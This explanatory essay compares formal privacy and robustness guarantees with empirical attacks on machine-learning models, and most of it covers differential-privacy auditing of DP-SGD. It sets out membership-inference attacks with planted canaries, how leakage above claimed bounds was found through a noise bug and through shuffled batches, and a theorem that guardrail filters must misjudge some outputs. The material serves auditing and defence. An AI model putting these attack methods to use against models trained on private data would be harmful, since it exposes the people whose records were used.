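# When formal guarantees and empirical attacks disagree about whether a model is safe

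## What a proof shows and what an attack shows

Researchers have two ways to find out whether a machine-learning model is safe from people who want to misuse it. They can prove a formal guarantee, a mathematical statement that a defined kind of harm stays below a limit for every attack in a defined class, provided certain conditions hold. Or they can attack the model and record how much harm they cause. The two results sometimes disagree. For example, one program for training models on private data had a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21, where ε limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model and a smaller value means more privacy. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, attacked the program and measured an ε of at least 2.79.

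Developers already use such guarantees in products. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained its VaultGemma language model with differential privacy, the technique ε comes from, and that Meta publishes Opacus, an open-source library for training other models the same way. When a proof and an attack disagree about such a model, it helps to be exact about what each can establish.

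### The four parts of a guarantee

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, asked why attackers keep finding flaws in software that carries a security proof. Part of the answer lies in the form of the proof, which establishes that certain properties hold, within a certain model of the software, if certain assumptions are true. Guarantees about machine-learning models have the same conditional form:

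*If the premises hold, then for every attack A in the class T, H(A) ≤ b.*

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. Its engineers prove that nobody who queries the model can correctly guess whether a given patient's record was in the training data more than 60% of the time in the long run. (A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.) The premises are the conditions the proof needs, such as the training code adding random noise of a stated size at every step. T is the class of attacks the proof covers. It follows from the threat model, which is the engineers' assumptions about what an attacker knows, sees and can change. Here T contains everything people can do by querying the model. H is the definition of harm, in this case the rate of correct guesses, and b is the bound, 60%.

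Such a statement is strong because it holds "for every attack". Most defences respond to particular attacks, so an attacker needs to find only one route that they leave open. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a proof rules out a whole family of attacks at once. That family includes attacks that nobody has invented yet.

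The same four parts appear in guarantees about robustness (whether small changes to an input can change its classification), unlearning (removing the effect of some training data from a finished model) and watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in a model's output for a detector to recognise). The entries below are typical examples.

| Field | A premise | Attack class T | Harm H | Bound b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
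| Differential privacy | The training code limits each record's influence and adds noise exactly as specified | Any analysis of what the program releases | Telling whether one record was in the data | A limit set by ε and a small allowance δ |
| Certified robustness | Whatever the verifying program declares proved is true | Any change to the input up to a set size | A changed classification | No such change |
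| Certified unlearning | The training method has the mathematical properties that the proof needs | Any test of the model after the deletion | Telling it apart from a model that never saw the deleted data | A small statistical difference |
| Watermarking | The key stays secret | Any edit that alters at most a set share of the text | The detector misses the watermark | A small probability |

### Upper and lower bounds on harm

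An attack shows that a certain amount of harm is possible, so it gives a lower bound on the worst possible harm, while a proof gives an upper bound. If a tester guesses right 55 times in 100 about the hospital's patients, the most harmful attack in T does at least that well, because the tester's own attack belongs to T. The proof's upper bound is 60, so the true figure lies somewhere from 55 to 60. However far apart the bounds are, they contradict each other only if the lower bound exceeds the upper one, as it would if the tester were right 80 times in 100.

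Luck complicates the comparison a little. An attack with a long-run success rate of 60 per cent will score 65 or more in nearly one in five batches of 100 guesses. Careful auditors allow for this by reporting a figure below the raw score. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) counts an audit as valid if, with high probability, the lower bound it returns is no higher than the true value.

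Other people can check a witness without trusting whoever found it. The organisers of the 2025 contest for neural-network verifiers relied on this (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a property of a network or to find an input that violates it, and in general nobody knows the right answer to a contest problem beforehand. When two verifiers disagreed, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if it came with a valid counterexample. Some verifiers left out the network's output or gave one that did not match the organisers' own calculation, so the organisers discarded all the reported outputs, ran the submitted inputs through the networks and judged by the results.

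Attacking a model cannot establish that it is safe. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can establish that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure. This is the usual argument for wanting a proof.

### Attacks that beat the bound

Suppose that someone does guess right 80 times in 100 against the hospital's model, over enough trials to rule out luck. If the theorem is correct, this attack refutes only the claim that the theorem applies to the model the hospital is running. The theorem is a conditional statement, so a counterexample would have to meet every premise, belong to T and cause more than b of the harm H. A correct theorem has no counterexamples, so the attack must depart from the theorem's terms in some way.

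That claim is about the world, so mathematics cannot settle it. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot argue that whether a real system meets a set of assumptions is always an empirical question, so a rigorous proof combined with a less rigorous belief about the system never yields a rigorous guarantee about it. They still value proofs, because a guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". Their example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. Its security depends on a small set of well-understood assumptions, and after reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it, researchers could use those assumptions to work out where the weakness might be.

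An investigator of the hospital's case also has a short list of explanations, and the simplest is that the proof is wrong. *The engineers dropped a factor of two in one line of algebra, and the correct limit is 85, not 60.* Such mistakes do survive publication. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) checked the exact computer calculations behind a proof published in a mathematical physics journal and found 11 defects that affect it. Zheng concludes that the published calculations do not prove the theorem, but that the defects do not refute it either. Similarly, an error in a safety proof removes the guarantee but does not by itself show whether anyone can do more harm than b.

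Software that checks every step of a proof, such as Lean, catches errors in the reasoning but cannot check that the theorem being proved is the one people meant to state. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library of statistical learning theory, identifies a successful proof of a wrongly stated goal as the most dangerous failure encountered in the project. Three wrong statements survived several rounds of AI review, and only a human who constructed counterexamples found them.

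A correct proof can still have a premise that is false of the running system. For example, a proof may require fresh noise at every training step while the code reuses the same noise, which lets an attacker subtract it. A coding error caused the clash between 0.21 and 2.79, and such errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affect their guarantees. The mismatch can also come from the proof. According to Wang and colleagues, many published privacy proofs leave out a division that the real training procedure performs, so they apply to a slightly different procedure. The same problem occurs in hardware. Böhme recounts an analysis of two processor designs that isolate sensitive programs from the rest of a device, both of which came with formal security proofs. The analysts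 listed nine assumptions and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

Sometimes every premise is true but the attack lies outside T. For example, the proof might cover people who put questions to the model, while the attacker copies a backup of the training server. Herley and van Oorschot describe a case involving SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Researchers had proved a variant of it secure, but others extracted small amounts of information by sending fragments of encrypted data and watching how the receiving program reacted. The model behind the proof left out the different ways real programs report errors. Proofs about image classifiers have a similar limit. They usually cover pixel changes up to some total size, and Cullen and colleagues note that these proofs are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture.

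The remaining possibility is that people care about a harm other than H. For example, the guarantee limits what the model reveals about any single patient, but a journalist uses the model to learn that one village has a high rate of a hereditary disease. The proof is right, its premises are true, and the attack may even belong to T. The bound on H still holds, but it doesn't cover the harm that upset people. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses f for the property a certificate verifies and F for the security property people wanted.

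Real cases do not always fit just one of these headings. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers used some 200,000 lines of proof to verify that information could not flow where the security policy forbade it. The Spectre attack later violated that confidentiality by measuring small differences in how long the processor took. Böhme treats this as a missing property, since nobody had required the running time to be independent of secret data. One could also say that an attacker with an accurate clock was outside T. Either way, the repair is to make the proof take timing into account.

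### Attacks that fall short of the bound

When the measured harm is far below b, the proof and the attack are consistent, but people still want to know which figure to believe. The bound may be loose. *The hospital's proof allows 95 correct guesses in 100 because the engineers assumed the worst at every training step, although no attacker can get beyond 55.* A bound of 99.9 in 100 would be vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out almost nothing. Or the attacks may have been weak. *A tester tries one published attack for an afternoon and scores 51. Later, a rival who has studied how the hospital adds noise scores 59.* The rival's attack is adaptive, meaning that its designer knew the defence and built the attack against it.

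*It's Our Loss* (2024) gives two possible explanations for measured leakage that is much lower than the proved limit. A better attack might raise the measurement, or a better analysis might lower the bound. The size of the gap does not show which explanation is right, and both could be.

A gap can also arise because the proof and the test often concern different attackers. The standard privacy proof for training neural networks assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, although developers usually release only the final version. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that researchers need this assumption partly because they have few ways to prove anything about the more realistic attacker. A tester who sees only the final model therefore explores a small part of T. The bound might be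 far too pessimistic for the attacker outside the hospital, even if it is exact for the one in the proof.

Researchers disagree about how much reassurance a failed attack provides. Annamalai and colleagues write that if an auditor fails to refute a privacy claim, users can be assured, at some level of confidence, that the program satisfies it. Tramèr and colleagues planted one specially chosen record in the training data to see whether they could detect it. They say that failing to detect it would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee covers all possible records. The second position is safer, because a confidence level of 95 or 99 per cent accounts for chance in the attack that the auditor ran, not for attacks that the auditor did not think of. Tests of ordinary software can miss flaws too. Böhme mentions Suricata, a program for detecting network intrusions, in which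 years of automated testing missed a one-line division by zero that a person found by auditing the code.

### Theorems that a safeguard must fail

The disagreement can also run the other way, with pessimistic mathematics and reassuring tests. *A theorem establishes that any filter on the hospital's chatbot must misjudge some message, and testers send 10,000 ordinary questions without seeing a mistake.*

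Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a theorem of this type in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They consider a language model that can produce any finite string of text, and a filter that should block every output a rule forbids and pass every other output. Such a filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action when run is not. For such a rule, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs.

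A filter can err on infinitely many outputs and still rarely err in use. Suppose a model produces the first output in a list of all possible outputs with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. A filter that errs on every output after the twentieth errs on infinitely many, but the model produces one of them only about once in a million uses. Amer and colleagues accordingly say that their theorem sets no positive lower limit on the average error rate, and that measurements of that rate can matter a great deal to a deployment decision without refuting the theorem.

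Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reach the same point starting from the theorem that any language model must give false answers to infinitely many inputs. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a false answer can still be made arbitrarily close to zero. Both theorems hold, and on their account a developer whose model hallucinates too often should blame the data or the algorithm rather than the impossibility result.

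The theorem about filters does not apply directly to a model that stops at a maximum length, because such a model cannot produce every finite string. A perfect filter for its outputs exists in principle, but the mathematics provides no general method for building one. The tests also offer limited reassurance, because testers draw ordinary messages and attackers do not. Amer and colleagues show that a small average error does not limit the losses from someone who deliberately chooses outputs. A filter that errs once in a million ordinary uses can fail every time against a person who has found one message on which it errs.

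## Measuring privacy leakage on the same scale as the proof

Proofs and attacks are easiest to compare in differential privacy, because an auditor can convert an attack's success rates into a value of ε and check it against the claimed one.

### What ε and δ limit

Differential privacy concerns neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record. Let D be the hospital's records without a certain patient, and D′ the same records with that patient included. A program M that uses randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

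*Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ,*

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, taking part can make no outcome more than about 1.11 times as likely. If ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981. The allowance δ, often 0.00001, covers rare outcomes that exceed the ratio.

Some proofs define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a record, and others by replacing one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the two kinds of guarantee typically differ by a factor of two, as Annamalai and colleagues explain. An auditor who replaces records but compares the result with an ε for adding or removing them could report a violation in a correct program.

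### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which changing the model's parameters alters its error fastest), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. DP-SGD limits what any example can contribute. In the version that Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, set out, each step has four parts:

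1. **Sample.** Each of the n records enters the batch independently with probability q.
2. **Clip.** The program computes each record's gradient and shortens it to length C if it is longer.
3. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. **Update.** It divides the result by the expected batch size, qn, multiplies it by a step size and subtracts it from the parameters.

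Clipping ensures that one patient's record moves the sum by at most C. An attacker who knows everything else about the step must therefore distinguish between two bell curves with standard deviation σC and centres at most C apart. With σ = 2, the centres are at most half a standard deviation apart, so the curves overlap heavily. Sampling makes the record even harder to detect, since most batches don't include it.

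Training takes thousands of steps, and each one can leak a little. Simply adding up the ε of every step is valid but useless. According to Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, it gives an ε far above 10,000 for an accurate network. Engineers instead use a privacy accountant, a program that adds up a finer measure of loss. One such measure is the Rényi divergence, a kind of average of the ratio between the two output probabilities, in which a number α sets how heavily large ratios count. If the divergence of each step is at most ρ, that of T steps is at most Tρ, and the whole training run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

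*ε = Tρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).*

For example, 1,000 steps that each cost 0.002 at α = 11, with δ = 0.00001, give ε = 2 + 1.15 = 3.15.

### From an attack to a lower bound

A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Auditors usually run it on a canary, a record they plant for the purpose. Nasr and colleagues planted blank or mislabelled pictures and measured the finished model's error on them. A model trained on a mislabelled picture tends to learn the wrong label, so a small error suggests that the picture was in the training data. For language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) scores a planted text by how much fine-tuning raised the probability that the model assigns to it. The attack guesses that the text was in the training data when the score passes a threshold.

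Now let S in the definition be the set of all models on which the attack fires. The probability of S under D′ is then the true positive rate (TPR), the share of models trained with the canary on which the attack fires. Under D it is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of models trained without it on which the attack fires anyway. The definition becomes

*TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,*

and turning it round gives the audit formula:

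*ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).*

A matching formula uses the guesses of "absent", and auditors report whichever bound is larger.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 300 of the first group and 10 of the second. The TPR is 0.3, the FPR is 0.01, and δ is too small to matter, so the estimate of ε is ln(0.3/0.01), or about 3.4. Both rates are subject to chance, so the auditor calculates a 95% interval for each with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. The TPR could be as low as 0.272 and the FPR as high as 0.0183, which makes the lower bound on ε ln(0.272/0.0183), or about 2.7. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the bound holds with at least 95% confidence. It would refute a claim that ε = 2 but is consistent with a claim that ε = 8.

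This attack's overall accuracy is only 64.5%. When δ = 0 and the canary is equally likely to be present or absent, differential privacy limits accuracy to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so the hospital's limit of 60% corresponds to ε ≈ 0.41. Accuracy alone would demonstrate an ε of only 0.6 for this attack. The attack demonstrates a much larger ε because it is nearly always right when it fires, so auditors look for attacks that fire rarely and almost never wrongly.

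The number of models also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can report. A perfect attack would detect the canary in all 1,000 models trained with it and in none of the others. The Clopper–Pearson intervals would still allow an FPR as high as 0.0037 and a TPR as low as 0.9963, which gives a lower bound of about 5.6. The bound would be the same even if the training program provided no privacy protection, and refuting a claim of ε = 8 this way would require at least about 11,000 models of each kind.

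Auditors can get round this limit by assuming that the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal spread. A single number μ, the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations, then describes how well any threshold would separate them. The auditor can estimate μ from common outcomes and use it to calculate how often rare ones occur. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the general formula needed 100 million observations to match the proof, while the bell-curve method needed 1,000. In the worked example, the same 300 and 10 firings would give a lower bound of about 7 instead of 2.7, and all of the increase comes from the assumption. The assumption is reasonable when the auditor looks at single steps of DP-SGD, where the noise is Gaussian. It is less reliable for a finished model, and Modi and colleagues give counterexamples in which the method has no formal validity. The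 number of canaries also limits how large an estimate the method can produce. Mitchell and colleagues use 3,000 canaries in training and 3,000 outside it, and in their set-up even a perfect attack would give an estimate of μ = 7.17.

### What the auditor can plant and see

The attacker in the standard proof for DP-SGD sees every step and can choose the gradient that the canary contributes. Audits vary both powers. The auditor may insert a gradient directly into the sum, or insert only an input, such as a picture, and let the program compute the gradient. The auditor may also see every intermediate model or only the final one. Papers name these settings inconsistently. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reserves "hidden state" for auditors who see only the final model but can still interfere during training, whereas Modi and colleagues use it whenever the intermediate models stay secret.

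An auditor with both powers can measure, at every step, how far the noisy sum points in the direction of the planted gradient. One training run therefore gives thousands of observations, and Nasr and colleagues needed only two runs. They audited a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with a claimed ε of 8. Their lower bound on ε was 5.8 with Clopper–Pearson limits and 7.1 with a Bayesian method. A 2021 audit with the same powers had found a lower bound below 1 on the same kind of data. The proved bound was 8 in both cases, so most of the apparent safety margin in 2021 came from weak auditing.

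The drawback of this efficiency is that the auditor measures the leakage of single steps and relies on the accountant's mathematics to add it up. Nasr and colleagues also put the canary in every batch in most of these tests, and they warn that such an audit will probably miss a fault in the sampling.

When the researchers planted pictures instead of gradients, still watching every training step, the leakage they measured was close to the proven limit for claimed values below 10 on one type of network, but well below the limit on another. When they could see only the final model, 2,000 training runs gave a lower bound of about 1.6, compared with a claimed 8. They found no leakage on a dataset of random pixels and labels.

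The lower bound on ε from an audit depends heavily on the choice of canary. Modi and colleagues trained 400 models for each audit, with a claimed ε of 10. On CIFAR-10, using the same training method, a mislabelled image gave a lower bound of 0.47, while an image constructed along the direction in which the training data vary least gave 2.93.

Stronger audits of the final model give the auditor more influence over training. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the model's starting parameters to make the canary's effect easiest to detect. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) inserted their own gradients throughout training but examined only the final model. Both audits measured leakage close to the proved bound, so keeping the intermediate models secret does not by itself protect against an attacker with that much influence.

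### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Most of these figures are somewhat too high because auditors commonly try every attack threshold on their data and report the highest resulting bound. The chosen threshold partly fits the noise in that sample, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that this was "technically not valid" but followed the common practice.

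In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of choosing the threshold and calculating the bound on the same data. They simulated audits of a program whose true privacy level they knew. At most 5% of the lower bounds should have exceeded the true value, but up to 19.4% did, and collecting more data made the problem worse. Two valid alternatives are to choose the threshold on part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest, or to use limits that hold for all thresholds at once.

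They then repeated several published audits and recalculated the bounds. The table gives the average bounds. The last row is an audit by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), whose original method was already valid but could be improved. The audits use different data and networks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Auditor plants | Auditor sees | Claimed ε | Original method | Best valid method |
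|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Every step | 8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Gradients | Last model | 8 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| An input, after choosing the starting parameters | Last model | 10 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| An input | Last model | 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The correction matters most when the claimed ε is small. For the audit with planted gradients and access to every step, at a claimed ε of 1, the original method gave a lower bound of 0.54 and the best valid method gave 0.04. However, the valid methods are more conservative than the 95% level requires. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than one audit in 200, although that level permits one in 20. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore attribute the reduction partly to this conservatism and partly to the original error.

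For an attacker who can plant gradients, the corrected audits still leave little room to prove a guarantee much stronger than ε = 8. The bound of 1.1 in the last row is harder to interpret because either a loose proof or a weak attack could explain it.

### Auditing in a single training run

Training a large language model 2,000 times to audit it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor prepares, say, 5,000 canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses "present" for the canaries with the highest scores and "absent" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

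The canaries all affect the same model, so their scores are not independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that, even so, if the program is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the auditor is no more likely to reach a high count of right guesses than someone making independent guesses that are each right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the estimate of ε is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the lower bound with 95% confidence is about 1.6. This method also has a ceiling, since even 5,000 right guesses out of 5,000 would show only that ε is at least about 7.4.

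In practice the results are much lower than the ceiling. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated this audit with planted gradients and a claimed ε of 8, the valid lower bound was about 3.1. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett show in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that better attacks cannot close the gap completely. An audit with many runs approaches the true ε of any program if the auditor picks the right datasets and keeps going. An audit with one run does not, for three reasons, which they illustrate with programs that have no differential privacy at all:

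- **Only a few records may suffer.** One program picks a record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the thousands of others, so guesses about many canaries are right only about half the time.
- **The bad outcome may be rare.** Another program publishes its whole dataset with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably show nothing.
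- **Records may hide one another.** A third program takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Somebody who knows every entry but one can work out the last. An auditor who tossed coins for all of them, and has to guess the results, can do no better than chance.

They call this last effect interference and consider it the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run. Differential privacy protects a patient from someone who knows all the other records, but the auditor has to guess about thousands of canaries whose effects mix in the same model.

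Some of the loss comes from the statistics, though, and better analysis can recover it. In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) treat each coin toss as one bit sent through a noisy channel, with the private program as the noise. They point out that the 2023 method is loose even for a program that only adds Gaussian noise to its answer. A single pair (ε, δ) describes such a program poorly, and using its full trade-off between false positives and false negatives gives a tight result. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) also used the full trade-off. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated their DP-SGD audit at a claimed ε of 8, the valid bound was 4.4.

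*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) went further by keeping the scores themselves, because turning a score into "present" or "absent" discards how high or low it was. Its auditor plants canary gradients, adds up each canary's signal over all the training steps, and compares the totals for canaries that were in the data with the totals for those that were not. Each group of totals approximately follows a bell curve. With the paper's settings (2,500 steps, q = 0.0819, σ = 2.62), the centres should theoretically be about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The auditor estimates both curves, allows for sampling error, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with them.

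On CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8, the audit by Agrawal and colleagues gave an estimate of 6.7, compared with 4.7 for the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.3 for that of Steinke and colleagues. It did better with 100 canaries than the older methods did with nearly 2,500. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the number of training steps without adjusting the noise, the true ε rose to 12.1. Their audit gave 9.8, which was high enough to expose the false claim of 8, while the older methods gave 6.7 and 4.3, both below 8.

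The gain requires that the canary's gradient have length C at every step, which the auditor can arrange, and that the real training records contribute nothing in the canary's direction. Agrawal and colleagues compared their scores with simulations that had no real records and found close agreement except in the extreme tails, where they had few observations. The confidence region behind the reported figures also has its stated coverage only as the number of canaries grows large. An auditor who relied on 6.7 as a strict lower bound would have to assume that both conditions held and that there were enough canaries.

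Annamalai and colleagues say an audit should be efficient (needing only one or two runs), end-to-end (testing the program without modifying it), and tight. They reviewed work up to January 2025 and found no audit of DP-SGD that was all three. The 2026 method needs one run and recovers 84% of the claimed ε, but the auditor has to plant gradients and watch every step, so a customer who receives only the finished model cannot use it.

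## Leakage above the proven bound

When an attack finds more leakage than a proven bound allows, the audit result seldom shows which premise failed, so someone usually has to read the code to find out.

### A batch size divided out twice

*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the training method behind the conflicting values 0.21 and 2.79. A neural network computes its output by passing the input forward through its layers, and its gradient by passing an error signal backward through them. Ordinary DP-SGD clips each example's finished gradient. Stevens and colleagues instead clipped the input to each layer to a length C₁ and the error signal to a length C₂, so that no example could add more than C₁ × C₂ to that layer's gradient. They reported 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at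 ε = 0.07.

Tramèr and colleagues audited the most accurate settings, which gave 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 0.00001. Their canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They chose it from 25 pictures, training 1,000 models on each. They used another 2,000 models to choose the attack's threshold, and discarded all these models before the audit.

They then trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it. The attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second, a ratio of about 28, although ε = 0.21 allows only about 1.23. After a very wide allowance for chance, the true positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%. The audit formula then gives ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274), or just over 2.79, with less than one chance in ten billion of error. Tramèr and colleagues say that 1,000 models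 would have been enough to refute ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. The other training records were ordinary MNIST digits, so the attack did not depend on a contrived dataset.

The mistake was in the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the quantity the noise protects. The program averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's signal was divided by 4,096 before clipping. With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01, one example could still change the averaged gradient by 0.01. The code divided by the batch size again and set the sensitivity to 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024. Noise is proportional to sensitivity, so the program added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed.

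A simple check would have caught this. If each of 4,096 examples can change the gradient by at most s, the whole gradient cannot be longer than 4,096 × s, but in the original program it was. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. Stevens and colleagues accepted the analysis and began raising the noise to the level their theory required. That repair makes the guarantee true but the model much less accurate, so the missing noise explains at least part of the method's apparent advantage.

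### Shuffled batches with a Poisson guarantee

A program can add the right amount of noise and still leak more than its stated ε if it doesn't form batches the way the usual proof assumes. The proof assumes Poisson sampling, which is the independent sampling in the DP-SGD steps above. If the hospital has 10,000 records and uses batches averaging 100, each record enters each batch with probability 1%. Batch sizes vary, and about 37% of the records appear in none of the first 100 batches. Most training software instead shuffles the records and cuts them into 100 batches of exactly 100, so every record appears once in each epoch, or pass through the data.

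Engineers prefer shuffling because picking records at random is slow when the data do not fit in memory, and because some hardware requires fixed-size batches. Until recently nobody could calculate a tight ε for shuffling, so many developers shuffled their data and reported the ε for Poisson sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, point out that the 2016 paper introducing DP-SGD described shuffling in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

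A simplified program shows why the difference matters. Each record contributes one number to its batch's sum: +1 for the target patient and −1 for everyone else. In the neighbouring dataset, a blank record contributing 0 replaces the target. Before the program adds noise, every batch of 100 sums to −100, except the one containing the target (−98) or the blank (−99). An attacker can therefore look for the one batch whose sum differs from the rest and estimate by how much. Poisson sampling prevents this because batch sizes vary, so a sum of −98 could also come from a batch of 98 ordinary records.

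With 10,000 batches, noise of σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, an attacker can guess "present" whenever some noisy sum is at least 4.25 above the usual level. This happens in about 3.4 of every million runs with the target and about 4 of every hundred billion without it, so the audit formula gives ε ≥ 10.99. The Poisson proof for the same noise and number of batches gives ε < 1.96. An attack that guesses "present" so rarely would be nearly useless in practice, but the definition of differential privacy covers it. Chua and colleagues calculated that the program would have an ε of 10.997 without shuffling, so shuffling provides almost no protection here. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, the Poisson bound is 0.031 and the lower bound for shuffling is 0.26.

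These lower bounds are calculations, so they involve no sampling error, but they apply to one epoch of a program that publishes only noisy sums. Chua, Kumar and colleagues extended them to many epochs in *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024). If the program shuffles once and keeps the same order, training for four epochs has the same effect on their bound as halving the noise. They also found that shuffling can need less noise than Poisson sampling when the target ε is large.

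In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for published models. They took 101 combinations of noise level, batches per epoch and number of epochs from two papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. For each combination, they simulated the noisy sums ten million times, assuming an attacker who controls every gradient. In about two-thirds of the combinations, shuffling leaked substantially more than the Poisson figure. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

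| Training data | Type of model | Batches per epoch | Claimed ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Image | 11 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 | Image | 440 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 | Language | 117 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | Language | 195 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat | Language | 254 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI | Language | 781 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The value in the last row is more than four times the claimed value. The image paper disclosed that it shuffled the data but reported the Poisson figure. The language-model paper did not mention shuffling, but its code used a standard data loader that shuffles.

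Annamalai and colleagues also audited networks during training, using 10,000 pictures of clothing and a claimed ε of 1. They measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. They suspect that the other records in a large batch interfere with their test and that many more observations might reveal a gap, so the second figure does not show that large batches are safe. They also chose their thresholds on the same data they used for the bounds, which inflates the results somewhat. This cannot explain the main finding, because their audits of the simplified program agreed with the lower bounds Chua and colleagues had calculated.

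Some programs do not shuffle properly. One shortcut, partial shuffling, mixes the records only within a small buffer, so a record near the start of the file always lands in an early batch. Another cuts the file into batches and then shuffles the batches, which keeps neighbouring records together. At a claimed ε of 0.1, full shuffling gave a measured 0.09, partial shuffling 0.29 and shuffling whole batches 1.00, ten times the claim. Annamalai and colleagues found code that shuffles whole batches in 290 public files, against about 10,800 with the correct order. Those files were for training without privacy, so the search shows that programmers make this mistake easily, but not that any private model was trained with it.

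### Small batches and strong attackers

A developer could reply that these attackers are unrealistic. To get 3.46, the attacker inserted a gradient for the target record, inserted an opposing gradient into each batch without that record, and observed every training step. When the attacker could insert only the target's own gradient, the measured leakage stayed below the Poisson figure in every setting that Annamalai and colleagues tried. The largest gaps they found also came with small batches.

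The reply is reasonable as a statement about risk. Nobody has shown that a person who downloads one of these models can learn more than the stated ε allows. But the developers claimed differential privacy, which also covers the stronger attackers, for the batch sizes they used. The language models in the table were trained with 117 to 781 batches per epoch, and their claimed ε of 3 was false for those settings. A weaker promise, such as ε = 3 against people who see only the final model, would need a separate proof.

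One repair is to change the program to fit the proof. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues use Poisson sampling with a maximum batch size. If the program draws too many records it drops some, and if it draws too few it fills the batch with dummy records that have no effect. Dropping records departs slightly from the proof, so they add a term to δ:

*extra δ = T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds the maximum],*

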